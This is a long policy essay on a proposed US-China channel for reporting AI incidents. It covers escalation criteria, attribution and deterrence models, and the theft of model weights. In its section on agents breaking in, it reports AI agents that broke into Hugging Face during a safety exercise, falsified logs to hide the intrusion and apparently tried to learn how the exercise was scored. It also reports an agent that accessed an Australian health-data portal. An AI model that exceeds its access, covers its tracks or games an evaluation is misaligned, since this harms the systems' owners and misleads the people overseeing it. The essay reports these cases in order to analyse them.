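The two governments had begun with an easier subject, the misuse of AI by criminals and other non-state groups, for which neither side had to blame the other. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

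Bessent made the new proposal to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and said it would move the two leading AI powers from "opaque to more transparency". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded American export controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen. Chinese officials confirmed that AI had come up but did not respond publicly to the proposal.

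Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. China's foreign ministry announced the channel in nearly the same words but used "AI incidents" instead, and said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Both governments also announced a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November.

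On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

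Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA found this understanding in none of the written statements released after the talks. The closest Chinese equivalent is Xi's remark that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from the state news agency Xinhua. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how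 the understanding would work.

The incident channel is on firmer ground, because both governments have committed to it in writing. But each did so in a single sentence.

### What counts as an incident

The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that "the real questions are whether the text defines an 'incident'" and "who sits at each end". His examples of what the word might cover were a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, and a market crash (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

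Bessent's standard of a national security event is broad, and each government would presumably apply it for itself. Experts who spoke to VOA were more specific. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without authorization. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical damage or heavy economic losses, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. Triolo's trigger is much easier to meet, because it would cover an agent that copied a database without authorization but damaged nothing, which is far less serious than Chan's example.

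A stolen model fits neither description well, because thieves can copy a model's weights without using an AI agent and the theft causes no immediate visible damage. It could still be a national security event, and Bessent's remarks in November may offer another way to include it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. He probably had runaway systems in mind, but a stolen American model could also qualify because it is still American. Without naming a suspect, Washington could tell Beijing that a copy was missing and might be running with its safeguards removed. Beijing could object that the channel was only for accidents.

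The governments have not announced who will staff the channel either. Triolo expected each to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. They could check a server address and have an agent shut down without first deciding who was to blame. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that both leaders should hear quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff would therefore need a way to pass a message upwards within minutes. If China instead gave the job to the Ministry of State Security, a complaint about spying would go to an agency the Americans often suspect, much as the American cyber warning of 2016 went to Russia's defence ministry.

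### Criteria for escalating an AI incident

Researchers have already tried to write the kind of definition the two governments lack. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a shorter companion to *Designing escalation criteria*, sets out eight criteria as a flowchart and describes tests of them. The flowchart gives each incident one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

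Officials using the flowchart first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they often exclude military uses. Under the third criterion, they escalate three kinds of incident immediately, without waiting to confirm harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other incidents, they check whether several smaller cases share a cause and should count as one. They then judge how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries, and whether it has done permanent damage across a border. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share.

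Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at which step each would trigger escalation and what evidence officials would have had by then.

| Test case | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage assisted by AI | Escalate |
| Large numbers of non-consensual deepfakes | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to people using chatbots | Escalate |
| Cluster of influence campaigns funded by the GRU | Escalate |
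| Poisoning of a model's data involving several AI agents | Escalate |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Autonomous agent acting against its developers' aims | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| Military targeting with AI | Discard |
| Credible warning sign that people failed to escalate | Discard |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's part was easy to identify. They were harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small events. A single deepfake might do limited damage, but the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 an hour at its peak. The people who designed the criteria did these walkthroughs themselves, so the results show where the logic breaks down better than they show how officials would perform under pressure.

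A government that suspects its rival could face three problems. The espionage case escalated immediately, while the autonomous agent produced only an alert. The two incidents differed in other ways, but officials who could not tell whether a state was behind an intrusion might not know which result to apply. The exclusion of military uses is also a problem, because the suspect state's army may have carried out the attack. Finally, the first step fits theft awkwardly, since human thieves can steal a model without using AI. An official who followed the flowchart literally could discard the theft before reaching the third criterion, an outcome Gomez and colleagues plainly did not intend.

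The case for escalating before harm occurs rests on situations where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must always report certain diseases, including smallpox, however few people have caught them. A laboratory whose model weights are stolen is in a similar position, because it cannot see what the thieves do with the model on their own computers.

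Existing laws mostly require companies to report AI incidents only after harm occurs. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The European Union's AI Act also generally requires reports only after harm. Washington cannot warn Beijing about a theft that a laboratory has kept secret. Triolo thought that the American and Chinese governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and only then agree on when to notify each other.

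### When AI agents break in on their own

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

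An investigator who had only Hugging Face's records would have had good reason to suspect a hostile state during those four days. There were many intruders, and they worked together and covered their tracks. Falsified logs are usually a sign that somebody knew the break-in was wrong and wanted to avoid blame, but here no person had ordered the break-in or the cover-up. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later concluded that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the exercise was scored, which an investigator was unlikely to guess from the victim's computers.

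Sisson divides AI incidents into deliberate attacks using AI and accidents or unexpected behaviour during research. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on intent, and most of the evidence of intent is in the developer's records. The victim can see what an agent did, but only the developer can readily show what instructions it had, which exercise it belonged to and when staff learned what it had done.

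The second case shows how slowly that information can travel. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for health data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September.

Australia, a close ally of the United States, had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have had more. If the portal had been Chinese and technicians in Beijing had found the agent in July, they would have seen software from a leading American company inside a store of citizens' medical data. They would have heard nothing from Washington, which might not have known about it. If OpenAI had then said in September that it was an accident, the explanation would have looked like one prepared after the agent was caught.

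With this situation in mind, Christopher LaRoche called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway".

Timing could provide some of that assurance. A government that reports its own runaway AI agent before the victim notices is more believable than one that answers a complaint, because a spy would seldom reveal an undetected operation. This is the strongest argument for an incident channel, but it depends on the company detecting the agent early and telling its government at once, and neither happened in the Medicare case.

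The developer's records would be the other source of assurance, but sharing an agent's instructions and logs may reveal unreleased models, security weaknesses or secret government work. Triolo said the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. After the Hugging Face incident, the recipient would also want to know whether the agent had altered the logs.

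### Why Beijing leaves hotlines unanswered

The two countries already have emergency lines between their leaders, set up in 1998, and between their defence ministries, set up in 2008. In several crises, however, Chinese officials have not answered. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not return his calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. His ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

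China's silence on crisis lines is partly due to how Beijing makes decisions. A duty officer generally cannot speak for the government until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, and the leaders may first want to know what happened. Silence can also be a deliberate protest. American officials say China also objects that crisis lines work like a seat belt for a speeding driver, because the Americans may send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast if they feel safer doing so.

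Each of these reasons could apply to AI incidents. An agent can do a lot of damage in the hours leaders take to agree on a reply. Beijing is most likely to refuse a call when relations are bad, which is also when each side is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Chinese officials may also suspect that a channel for reporting runaway agents would make American laboratories less careful about releasing agents.

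But China has a reason to answer this line that it did not have in 2001 or 2023. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Australian portal were American, so China may want to hear about the next escape as much as Washington wants to report it. Junior staff might also be able to answer a technical message without taking a political position. If the two governments gave them the authority in advance, they could confirm that the message had arrived, check an address and ask a hosting company to disconnect a server.

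The September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the two governments keep the AI channel separate from the military one, Beijing could suspend military calls in a dispute over Taiwan and still accept a warning about a runaway AI agent. But China suspended several forms of contact at once in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, so it might suspend both channels together.

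### Using the channel for a suspected attack

Suppose an AI agent working through rented servers in Shanghai is shutting down computers at hospitals in Ohio, and American intelligence suspects that a contractor of China's Ministry of State Security is running it. If the Chinese government didn't intend this, it may be able to stop the agent faster than anyone else. If the ministry ordered the attack, the agent's operators already know what it is doing and expect the hospitals to notice. The United States would risk little by sending a short message, as long as it included only what the hospitals' own computers had recorded.

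Such a message could list the servers and the times of the intrusions, describe the damage and ask the Chinese government to disconnect the servers. It could also ask whether anyone in China had lost control of an AI agent. It should leave out the contractor's name, which came from intelligence, and it should not threaten retaliation. The staff who receive the message could only pass a threat on to their superiors, and an ambassador or a president can deliver one with more authority.

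Beijing's answer would be hard to trust. Russia could not easily tell Theresa May that it had lost a nerve agent, because it claimed to have none left, but any government can now say that an AI agent escaped, and OpenAI has made that excuse plausible. If Beijing were guilty, it could disconnect the servers, express regret and promise an investigation. The hospitals would be working again, which was Washington's most urgent need, but the Americans would know little more about who had attacked them.

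They could test the excuse by asking for details that an honest government should be able to find, such as which model the agent used, who operated it and what it had been told to do. A vague answer would be some evidence of guilt but not proof, because an innocent government might refuse to expose one of its companies or might still be investigating. American officials would face the same problem if Beijing asked for OpenAI's records.

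A guilty government could also learn from the message which of its servers the hospitals had missed. Chinese officials could ask for complete logs, saying they needed them to help, as Russia asked for a sample of the poison used in Salisbury. They could then use the logs to see which of the agent's actions had triggered an alarm. The American staff would have to decide in advance how much technical detail to give before seeing any result. A sensible rule would be to give enough to disconnect the machines, and more only after the Chinese side had disconnected them.

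Another risk is that an attacker sends a false warning. A government planning to disrupt hospitals could report a runaway agent an hour before the attack. Because early warning makes a report more believable, this would make the government appear to be acting responsibly and delay any retaliation. The trick would be hard to repeat, because the victim would compare the warning with what followed. If an agent had really escaped, the sender would normally give the victim whatever it needed to block the agent, and the agent's targets would make little sense as a military plan.

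The Americans would probably not rely on the channel alone. They would warn other hospitals publicly, and they might also contact the hosting company in Shanghai directly. They could still accuse China later, after sending a message through the channel. But if they used details from China's reply in a public accusation, Chinese technicians would have less reason to answer the next message candidly, even if it concerned an agent that really had escaped.

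## What studies and models say about exposure and deterrence

In most cases so far, the accusation coincided with another event, such as an air raid, an army reform or an election campaign, so it is hard to tell what the accusation achieved. Researchers have tried to address this by comparing how several hacking groups reacted to exposure, and by building mathematical models of a victim that is unsure whom to blame. Nearly all of this work concerns public accusations.

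### How eight hacking groups reacted

Nine postgraduate students at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs wrote *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020) for Standard Chartered, a bank that wanted to know how leaks about hackers affected the hackers' operations. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled hackers who stay in a network for a long time. The study profiles only eight groups, although its summary gives the number as nine.

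The students chose well-known groups that companies or governments had exposed several times, two from each country where possible. For each group they made a timeline of attacks and marked the disclosures that should have hurt it because they described its tools or methods or named its members. They ignored lists of internet addresses and similar details, which hackers can easily replace. In March and April 2020 they interviewed specialists in industry, government and universities to check their conclusions.

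| Group | Believed to work for | Reaction to disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Chinese army | 153 days to return to normal in 2013; disappeared after criminal charges in 2014 |
| APT10 | Chinese Ministry of State Security | Paused for months in 2013 and 8–10 weeks in 2017; disappeared after charges in 2018 |
| Cobalt | Itself (criminals) | None |
| APT33 | Iran, probably as a proxy | None |
| APT34 | Iran, probably as a proxy | Paused for 8–10 weeks after one large leak |
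| APT38 | North Korea | None |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | Paused for about three months after charges in 2018 |
| APT29 | Russian civilian intelligence | None that the students could confirm |

The students concluded that exposure often forced hackers to spend time rebuilding their tools and servers, but generally did not stop them or disrupt them for long. The two Chinese groups were exceptions, though the students thought that their members and targets had probably moved to other groups. APT29 sometimes left taunting messages for investigators and used news about its own hacking as bait in emails to new victims.

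Mandiant's public report did more harm to APT1 because the group wrote its own malware and had to rebuild it. By about 2014, groups were developing new tools all the time, and public reports mostly stopped doing them serious harm. A 2013 report on APT10 stopped the group for months, but reports in 2015 and 2016 had little effect.

Coordination also helped. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC coordinated the publication of its report on APT10 with the companies whose networks the group had entered, so that they could all remove the hackers at once, but APT10 was working normally again about ten weeks later. APT34 was the subject of more than 25 major reports between 2016 and 2020, and it kept updating its malware, servers and tactics to avoid detection. Only one disclosure halted APT34 for weeks. It was an unusually large leak that may have come from an insider, and it matched hackers' real identities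 to their online names.

Criminal charges had more effect than companies' reports, at least against China and, briefly, against APT28. The students suggested that Beijing cared more than Moscow about its reputation, partly because it wanted foreign investment. One interviewee thought Russia enjoyed the publicity because it made the country look powerful. North Korea was already under so many sanctions that it had little left to lose, and Iran could say that its hackers were independent. These explanations are plausible, but the students could not test them.

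A private notice lacks most of the effects that made public exposure damaging. Because only the suspect reads it, it doesn't harm the suspect's reputation or help other victims find the hackers in their networks. It may still worry the hackers' superiors, who learn that another government has identified their people.

The students acknowledged that a pause in the hackers' activity might only mean that nobody was publishing, because they relied on public reports both to date the disclosures and to measure the activity. Many people believed APT29 had gone quiet after 2016, until the security company ESET reported in October 2019 that the group had been working with new tools all along. The students also did not compare the eight groups with hackers who had not been exposed, so they could not show that the survivors became more skilled because of exposure.

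Even APT1, which the study calls a clear case of lasting disruption caused by disclosure, is partly ambiguous. The group changed the registration details of five of its internet domains the day after Mandiant's report, and the report must have been the reason. The group's disappearance in 2014 is harder to attribute to the report, because Xi Jinping was reorganizing the army at the time.

### A model with one victim and several suspects

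*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to study why uncertain attribution weakens deterrence. The model has one defender and several possible attackers. In each round, at most one attacker, chosen at random, gets a chance to attack. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain by attacking.

The defender cannot see who attacked, only a signal, meaning all the evidence it has, such as the target, the server the attack came from and the style of the code. Each attacker is more likely to produce some signals than others, and the defender knows these probabilities. One possible signal is that nothing unusual happened. The defender can therefore miss an attack, see one that did not happen, or blame the wrong attacker.

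After seeing the signal, the defender may retaliate. Retaliation reduces the target's payoff by 1, and all other payoffs are measured in that unit. The defender gains *y* if the target was guilty and *y* − 1 if it was innocent. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *β*, its expected gain from retaliating is *y* − (1 − *β*), so it retaliates only if *β* is greater than 1 − *y*. When *y* is ¼, the defender needs to be more than 75% sure. An attacker attacks if its gain is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation.

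Baliga and colleagues' main result is that attackers encourage each other, even if they never communicate and do not care what happens to one another. If one suspect starts attacking more often, the defender will suspect it more, and the others less, after any given attack. The others then risk less by attacking, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues think this helps explain why, according to American officials, the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a likely suspect because of earlier attacks, including the one on Sony.

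An attacker that can imitate others will prefer to imitate one that attacks often or one whose attacks are usually easy to identify. A forged clue pointing to a particular state is more convincing if evidence normally points to that state only when it is guilty.

### How better detection can lead to more attacks

In one of the paper's examples, the defender is Iran and the possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. Over 90 rounds, Israel has the chance to attack in 30, Saudi Arabia in 30 and nobody in the other 30. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

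Iran can see two kinds of evidence, red and blue. An Israeli attack produces red evidence two-thirds of the time and otherwise goes undetected. A Saudi attack produces red evidence a third of the time and blue evidence a third of the time, and otherwise goes undetected. Blue evidence therefore always comes from a Saudi attack, and red evidence usually comes from an Israeli one.

In the example, an Israeli attack brings retaliation two-thirds of the time, so Israel attacks only when it would gain more than ⅔, which happens in 24 of its 30 chances. Saudi Arabia risks retaliation only when the evidence is blue, a third of the time, and it attacks in 15 of its 30 chances. These attacks produce red evidence 21 times. Israel is guilty in 16 of those cases, or 76%, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate against Israel. The attacks produce blue evidence five times, and Iran retaliates against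 Saudi Arabia each time.

Now Iran gets better at detection and no longer misses any Israeli attacks. The attacks it used to miss now leave blue evidence. If nobody changed their behaviour, Iran would see blue evidence 13 times, eight times from Israel and five from Saudi Arabia. It could not be 75% sure which of them had attacked, so it would stop retaliating after blue evidence. With no retaliation to fear, Saudi Arabia would attack in all 30 of its rounds. Ten of those attacks would leave red evidence, up from five. Israel's share of the red evidence would fall to 16 out of 26, or 62%, so Iran would stop retaliating against Israel too, and Israel would also attack every time.

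| In 90 rounds | Before | After Iran's detection improves |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks | 24 | 30 |
| Saudi attacks | 15 | 30 |
| Attacks Iran misses | 13 | 10 |
| Times Iran retaliates | 26 | 0 |

The new situation is stable because Israel is now responsible for two-thirds of the red evidence and half of the blue, and neither share is enough for Iran to act. Iran misses fewer attacks but suffers 60 attacks instead of 39. If the newly detected attacks had left red evidence, Iran would have been better off. Detecting more attacks can therefore weaken deterrence if the new evidence is especially hard to attribute.

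More evidence can also weaken deterrence, even with a single suspect. In another example, the United States sees apparent attacks from North Korean servers, some of them false alarms, and retaliates only if an attack is at least as likely as a false alarm. North Korea attacks in a quarter of the rounds. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Koreans use and that appears in a quarter of North Korean attacks. They are certain of North Korea's guilt when they find the code, but more doubtful than before when they don't, because its absence makes a false alarm more likely. The United States retaliates less often in those cases, and North Korea attacks more often, in a third of the rounds.

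Governments could face the same problem with intelligence sources. An agency that has often intercepted a rival's messages about its attacks may hesitate when it has no such message, and a rival that knew this could take more risks.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms always helps deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, if the victim can identify who carried out the newly detected ones at least as well as the rest. Missing an attack can even be better for deterrence than detecting it without knowing who was responsible, because an unexplained attack casts suspicion on the wrong state and makes the victim less sure about the others.

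These results depend on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. If a defender improves its intelligence secretly, attackers behave as before and the defender can only benefit, but the improvement deters no one. A private notice can change this by showing a suspect that the victim can detect its actions. The victim may want this, but the notice also lets the suspect work out what evidence the victim cannot get.

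### What the model suggests about mild responses

The model considers what happens when a defender acquires a new means of retaliation, though it has no option like a private notice. Adding a more damaging means always strengthens deterrence in the model, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender may be tempted to use it in cases where it would otherwise have retaliated more harshly.

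A private notice could weaken deterrence if a government sent one instead of imposing sanctions. Five Republican senators made a similar complaint about Obama's warnings in 2016, which they thought had taught Putin not to fear American threats. But the argument applies only if the government would otherwise have punished the suspect. If the evidence was too weak for that, a notice gives the suspect more to worry about than silence would.

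The defender can also do better by committing to a policy in advance. In an example with one attacker, the attacker strikes at every opportunity if the defender decides case by case how to respond, but only a quarter of the time if the defender can commit beforehand. The best commitment in that example is to retaliate more often when the evidence is strong and not at all when it is ambiguous, because ambiguous evidence is more likely to be a false alarm once attacks become rare.

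In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a shorter article for general readers, the three economists use this to advise the United States. They argue against concentrating on China and Russia and retaliating hard for every attack, because this would tempt other states to attack more and could lead the United States to punish the wrong state. They think the United States should respond forcefully when it has the right information and accept that it cannot deter every attack.

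They leave talks between the defender and the suspects to future research, but suggest that the defender can sometimes benefit from asking one suspect about the others. A suspect will say whatever makes retaliation against itself least likely, so the defender can learn little by asking about its own guilt. If the United States suspected both a Chinese contractor and a Russian one of an attack, it might learn something useful by asking Beijing about the Russians.

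### When a victim should tolerate an attack

In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) use a different game to study when a victim should publicly blame an attacker and when it should tolerate the attack. They find that the best choice depends on how vulnerable the attacker is, how much the victim knows and how much each side stands to gain or lose from each outcome.

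A victim that knows who attacked it may still do better by keeping quiet. Robert Axelrod, one of the four researchers, told R&D World that a victim should not always blame the attacker and retaliate, because "the attacker may not be vulnerable". An accusation will not change the behaviour of a government that has nothing to lose from it, and the accuser looks weak if it has no good way to follow up.

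Officials' decision not to publicly blame China for the 2015 theft of American personnel records fits this reasoning. The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* mentions the case as an example of the decisions the game models.

The same reasoning explains why North Korea kept hacking after the United States blamed it for the attack on Sony. But such a model shows which choice is best only after someone has estimated the gains and losses. American officials disagreed about these in 2015 and 2016, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate them.

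### Sharing evidence with a third party

The models do not account for the harm of losing an intelligence source, which is central to Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). They argue that governments often want to reveal that another state has broken international rules but stay silent for fear of exposing their sources and methods. An international organization can help if it can keep secrets, because a government can then share its intelligence and let the organization act on it.

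Carnegie and Carson studied the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not secretly developing nuclear weapons, using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

This is some of the best evidence that protecting sources can change what states do, but the agency's inspectors also gained wider rights of access in the 1990s, and it is hard to separate the effect of that access from the effect of better secrecy. The arrangement also gives influence to the governments with the best intelligence, since they choose what to share. It is in tension with the principle that international organizations should be open, because other states have to trust a judgment based on evidence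 they cannot see.

Secrecy can have other benefits. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an article on nuclear weapons, the same two scholars argue that publicizing violations can weaken a rule by showing other states how common the violations are and how much of a threat the violators pose. Governments that understand this choose which violations to publicize. If many governments were stealing AI models, announcing every theft could make stealing look normal.

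Britain used a similar approach after the Salisbury poisoning, when it let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the poison without giving Russia a sample. AI has no equivalent organization. Chemists can also verify a poison from a sample, but a judgment about who ordered an attack may depend on a source that no government would share. Carnegie and Carson's book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to companies' confidential information. This would matter in a case of model theft, because a laboratory might be as reluctant to share its logs as an intelligence agency is to share its intercepts.

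### Deciding whether to reveal a capability

*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, examines a related choice, whether a state should reveal a secret military capability. Revealing it can impress a rival, but the rival may then find a way to defeat it. The choice depends largely on whether the state can replace the capability and how the rival is likely to react.

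Exposing an intelligence source does less harm if the source is easy to replace. If an agency has planted software on twenty of a ministry's computers, it can lose one and keep watching through the others. The CIA's source in the Kremlin in 2016 was much harder to replace, which is why Obama's warnings to Putin had to be vague.

In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Florian Egloff and Max Smeets offer a guide for officials deciding what to do once they have identified an attacker. They start with the government's aim, because the same accusation can achieve one aim and fail at another. A government might want to establish rules of behaviour, deter the attacker, make it waste time, help potential victims protect themselves, build solidarity among allies, or show that its intelligence agencies are doing a good job. Officials should then consider the intelligence, how serious the incident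 was, the state of international relations and what they will do afterwards. They can accuse the attacker in public, tell it privately, or keep the discovery to themselves and perhaps some partners.

Egloff and Smeets ask officials to consider the intelligence they might gain from exposing an attacker, as well as what they might lose. A surprised attacker may reveal more about itself while it tries to clean up and find out how it was caught, if the victim is ready to watch. A government could also choose to expose the methods it finds hardest to detect, since the attacker may then switch to ones the government can see more easily. This calls for careful coordination, because other hackers who use the exposed methods may abandon them too, and an ally may be quietly watching the same group.

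A victim might also reveal the hackers' methods in a private notice, but this would put less pressure on the hackers to change them. A public report forces a change partly because thousands of companies can then look for those methods. If the victim tells only the suspect, its hackers may keep using the exposed method against everyone else.

Governments often cannot control what becomes public. For example, Canadian intelligence and the Russian security company Kaspersky both tracked the same French espionage operation. Egloff and Smeets advise governments to prepare a public statement early if they doubt they can control the flow of information. A company could publish the story the day after a victim state sends a private notice, and the suspect might think the victim leaked it.

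Egloff and Smeets illustrate the framework with the Dutch government's accusation that Russia tried to hack the OPCW. One example cannot show whether governments that follow the framework do better than governments that decide by instinct. Egloff and Smeets cite the Columbia students' findings, which support the part of the argument that says exposure may slow hackers down even when it fails to deter them.

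### The missing evidence on private notices

None of these researchers measured what happens after a government privately tells a suspect what it knows. The Columbia students looked at public disclosures and left out even the reports that security companies sell privately. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender cannot talk to the suspects, and the 2017 game compares public blame with tolerance. Egloff and Smeets include private warnings as an option but have no data on their results.

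Private notices are hard to study because the known cases are probably not typical. When a notice works, the suspect may quietly stop, and the victim has little reason to tell anyone. When it fails, the victim is more likely to go public and mention its earlier private approach, as the United States did with the Chinese firm Boyusec in 2017. That would make private notices look less effective than they are. But officials also like to take credit for warnings that seem to have worked, as Obama did in December 2016, which would have the opposite effect.

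Dylan and Maguire describe a private warning that became public and clearly failed. In November 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, told Putin how seriously Washington took the Russian military build-up near Ukraine and how much it knew about it. Russia invaded three months later. But an invasion is a much larger decision than a hacking operation, so Putin's determination to go ahead reveals little about whether a state would give up a stolen file or recall a contractor.

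Better evidence may exist in government archives. Under their 2015 agreement, American and Chinese ministers were supposed to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests, so officials must have kept some record of the requests and what followed. If they published only the number of requests, the reply times and whether the activity stopped, researchers could compare notices that contained evidence with those that did not, without learning any source's name. The AI incident channel could record the same figures from the start.

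Even with complete records, a drop in detected attacks could mean that the notice had worked or that the attackers had learned from it to hide better. FireEye's counts of Chinese break-ins raised the same problem.

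## A worked example of suspected model weight theft

### The public record

In the autumn of 2026, Alper wrote in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that only a few cases of stolen model weights had become public.

Those few cases may include leaks. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted a link to them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others had already downloaded them.

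The record of weight thefts may be short because thefts go unnoticed. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a laboratory could have a model stolen without knowing it, as SecurityWeek pointed out. A laboratory that does know may keep quiet, since the law seldom requires it to report a theft that has not yet done harm.

On 29 April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies, asking how many people could access each company's model weights and what policy it had for notifying the government if a foreign actor copied them. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reprints the letter, which compares a theft of weights to stealing a finished product instead of a blueprint. The senators asked any company without a policy to explain why, so they evidently did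 not assume that every company had one.

On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead with a single click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately comment.

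In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published the main study of how to protect weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also estimates which attackers could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that RAND concluded laboratories may need government help to keep out a determined state.

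Researchers have since worked on the highest level, Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposed buildings for this level, with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND thinks they could be built now with proven technology. But they would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency work. A laboratory that serves millions of customers and changes its models every few months could not easily move into one. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) listed protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

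The best-known account of a state stealing a frontier model is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American model early in 2027. An AI system that monitors the company's network detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president approves cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but the attacks do little damage. The scenario is evidence only of what some forecasters found plausible.

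### Why a stolen copy is different from an attack

When an AI agent is shutting down hospital computers, a rival government can end the attack by disconnecting a server. That does not undo a theft of weights, because the thieves may have other copies. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that weights "cannot be unreleased" after a theft. Even an innocent government that finds the thieves and wipes their disks could not prove to Washington that it had found every copy.

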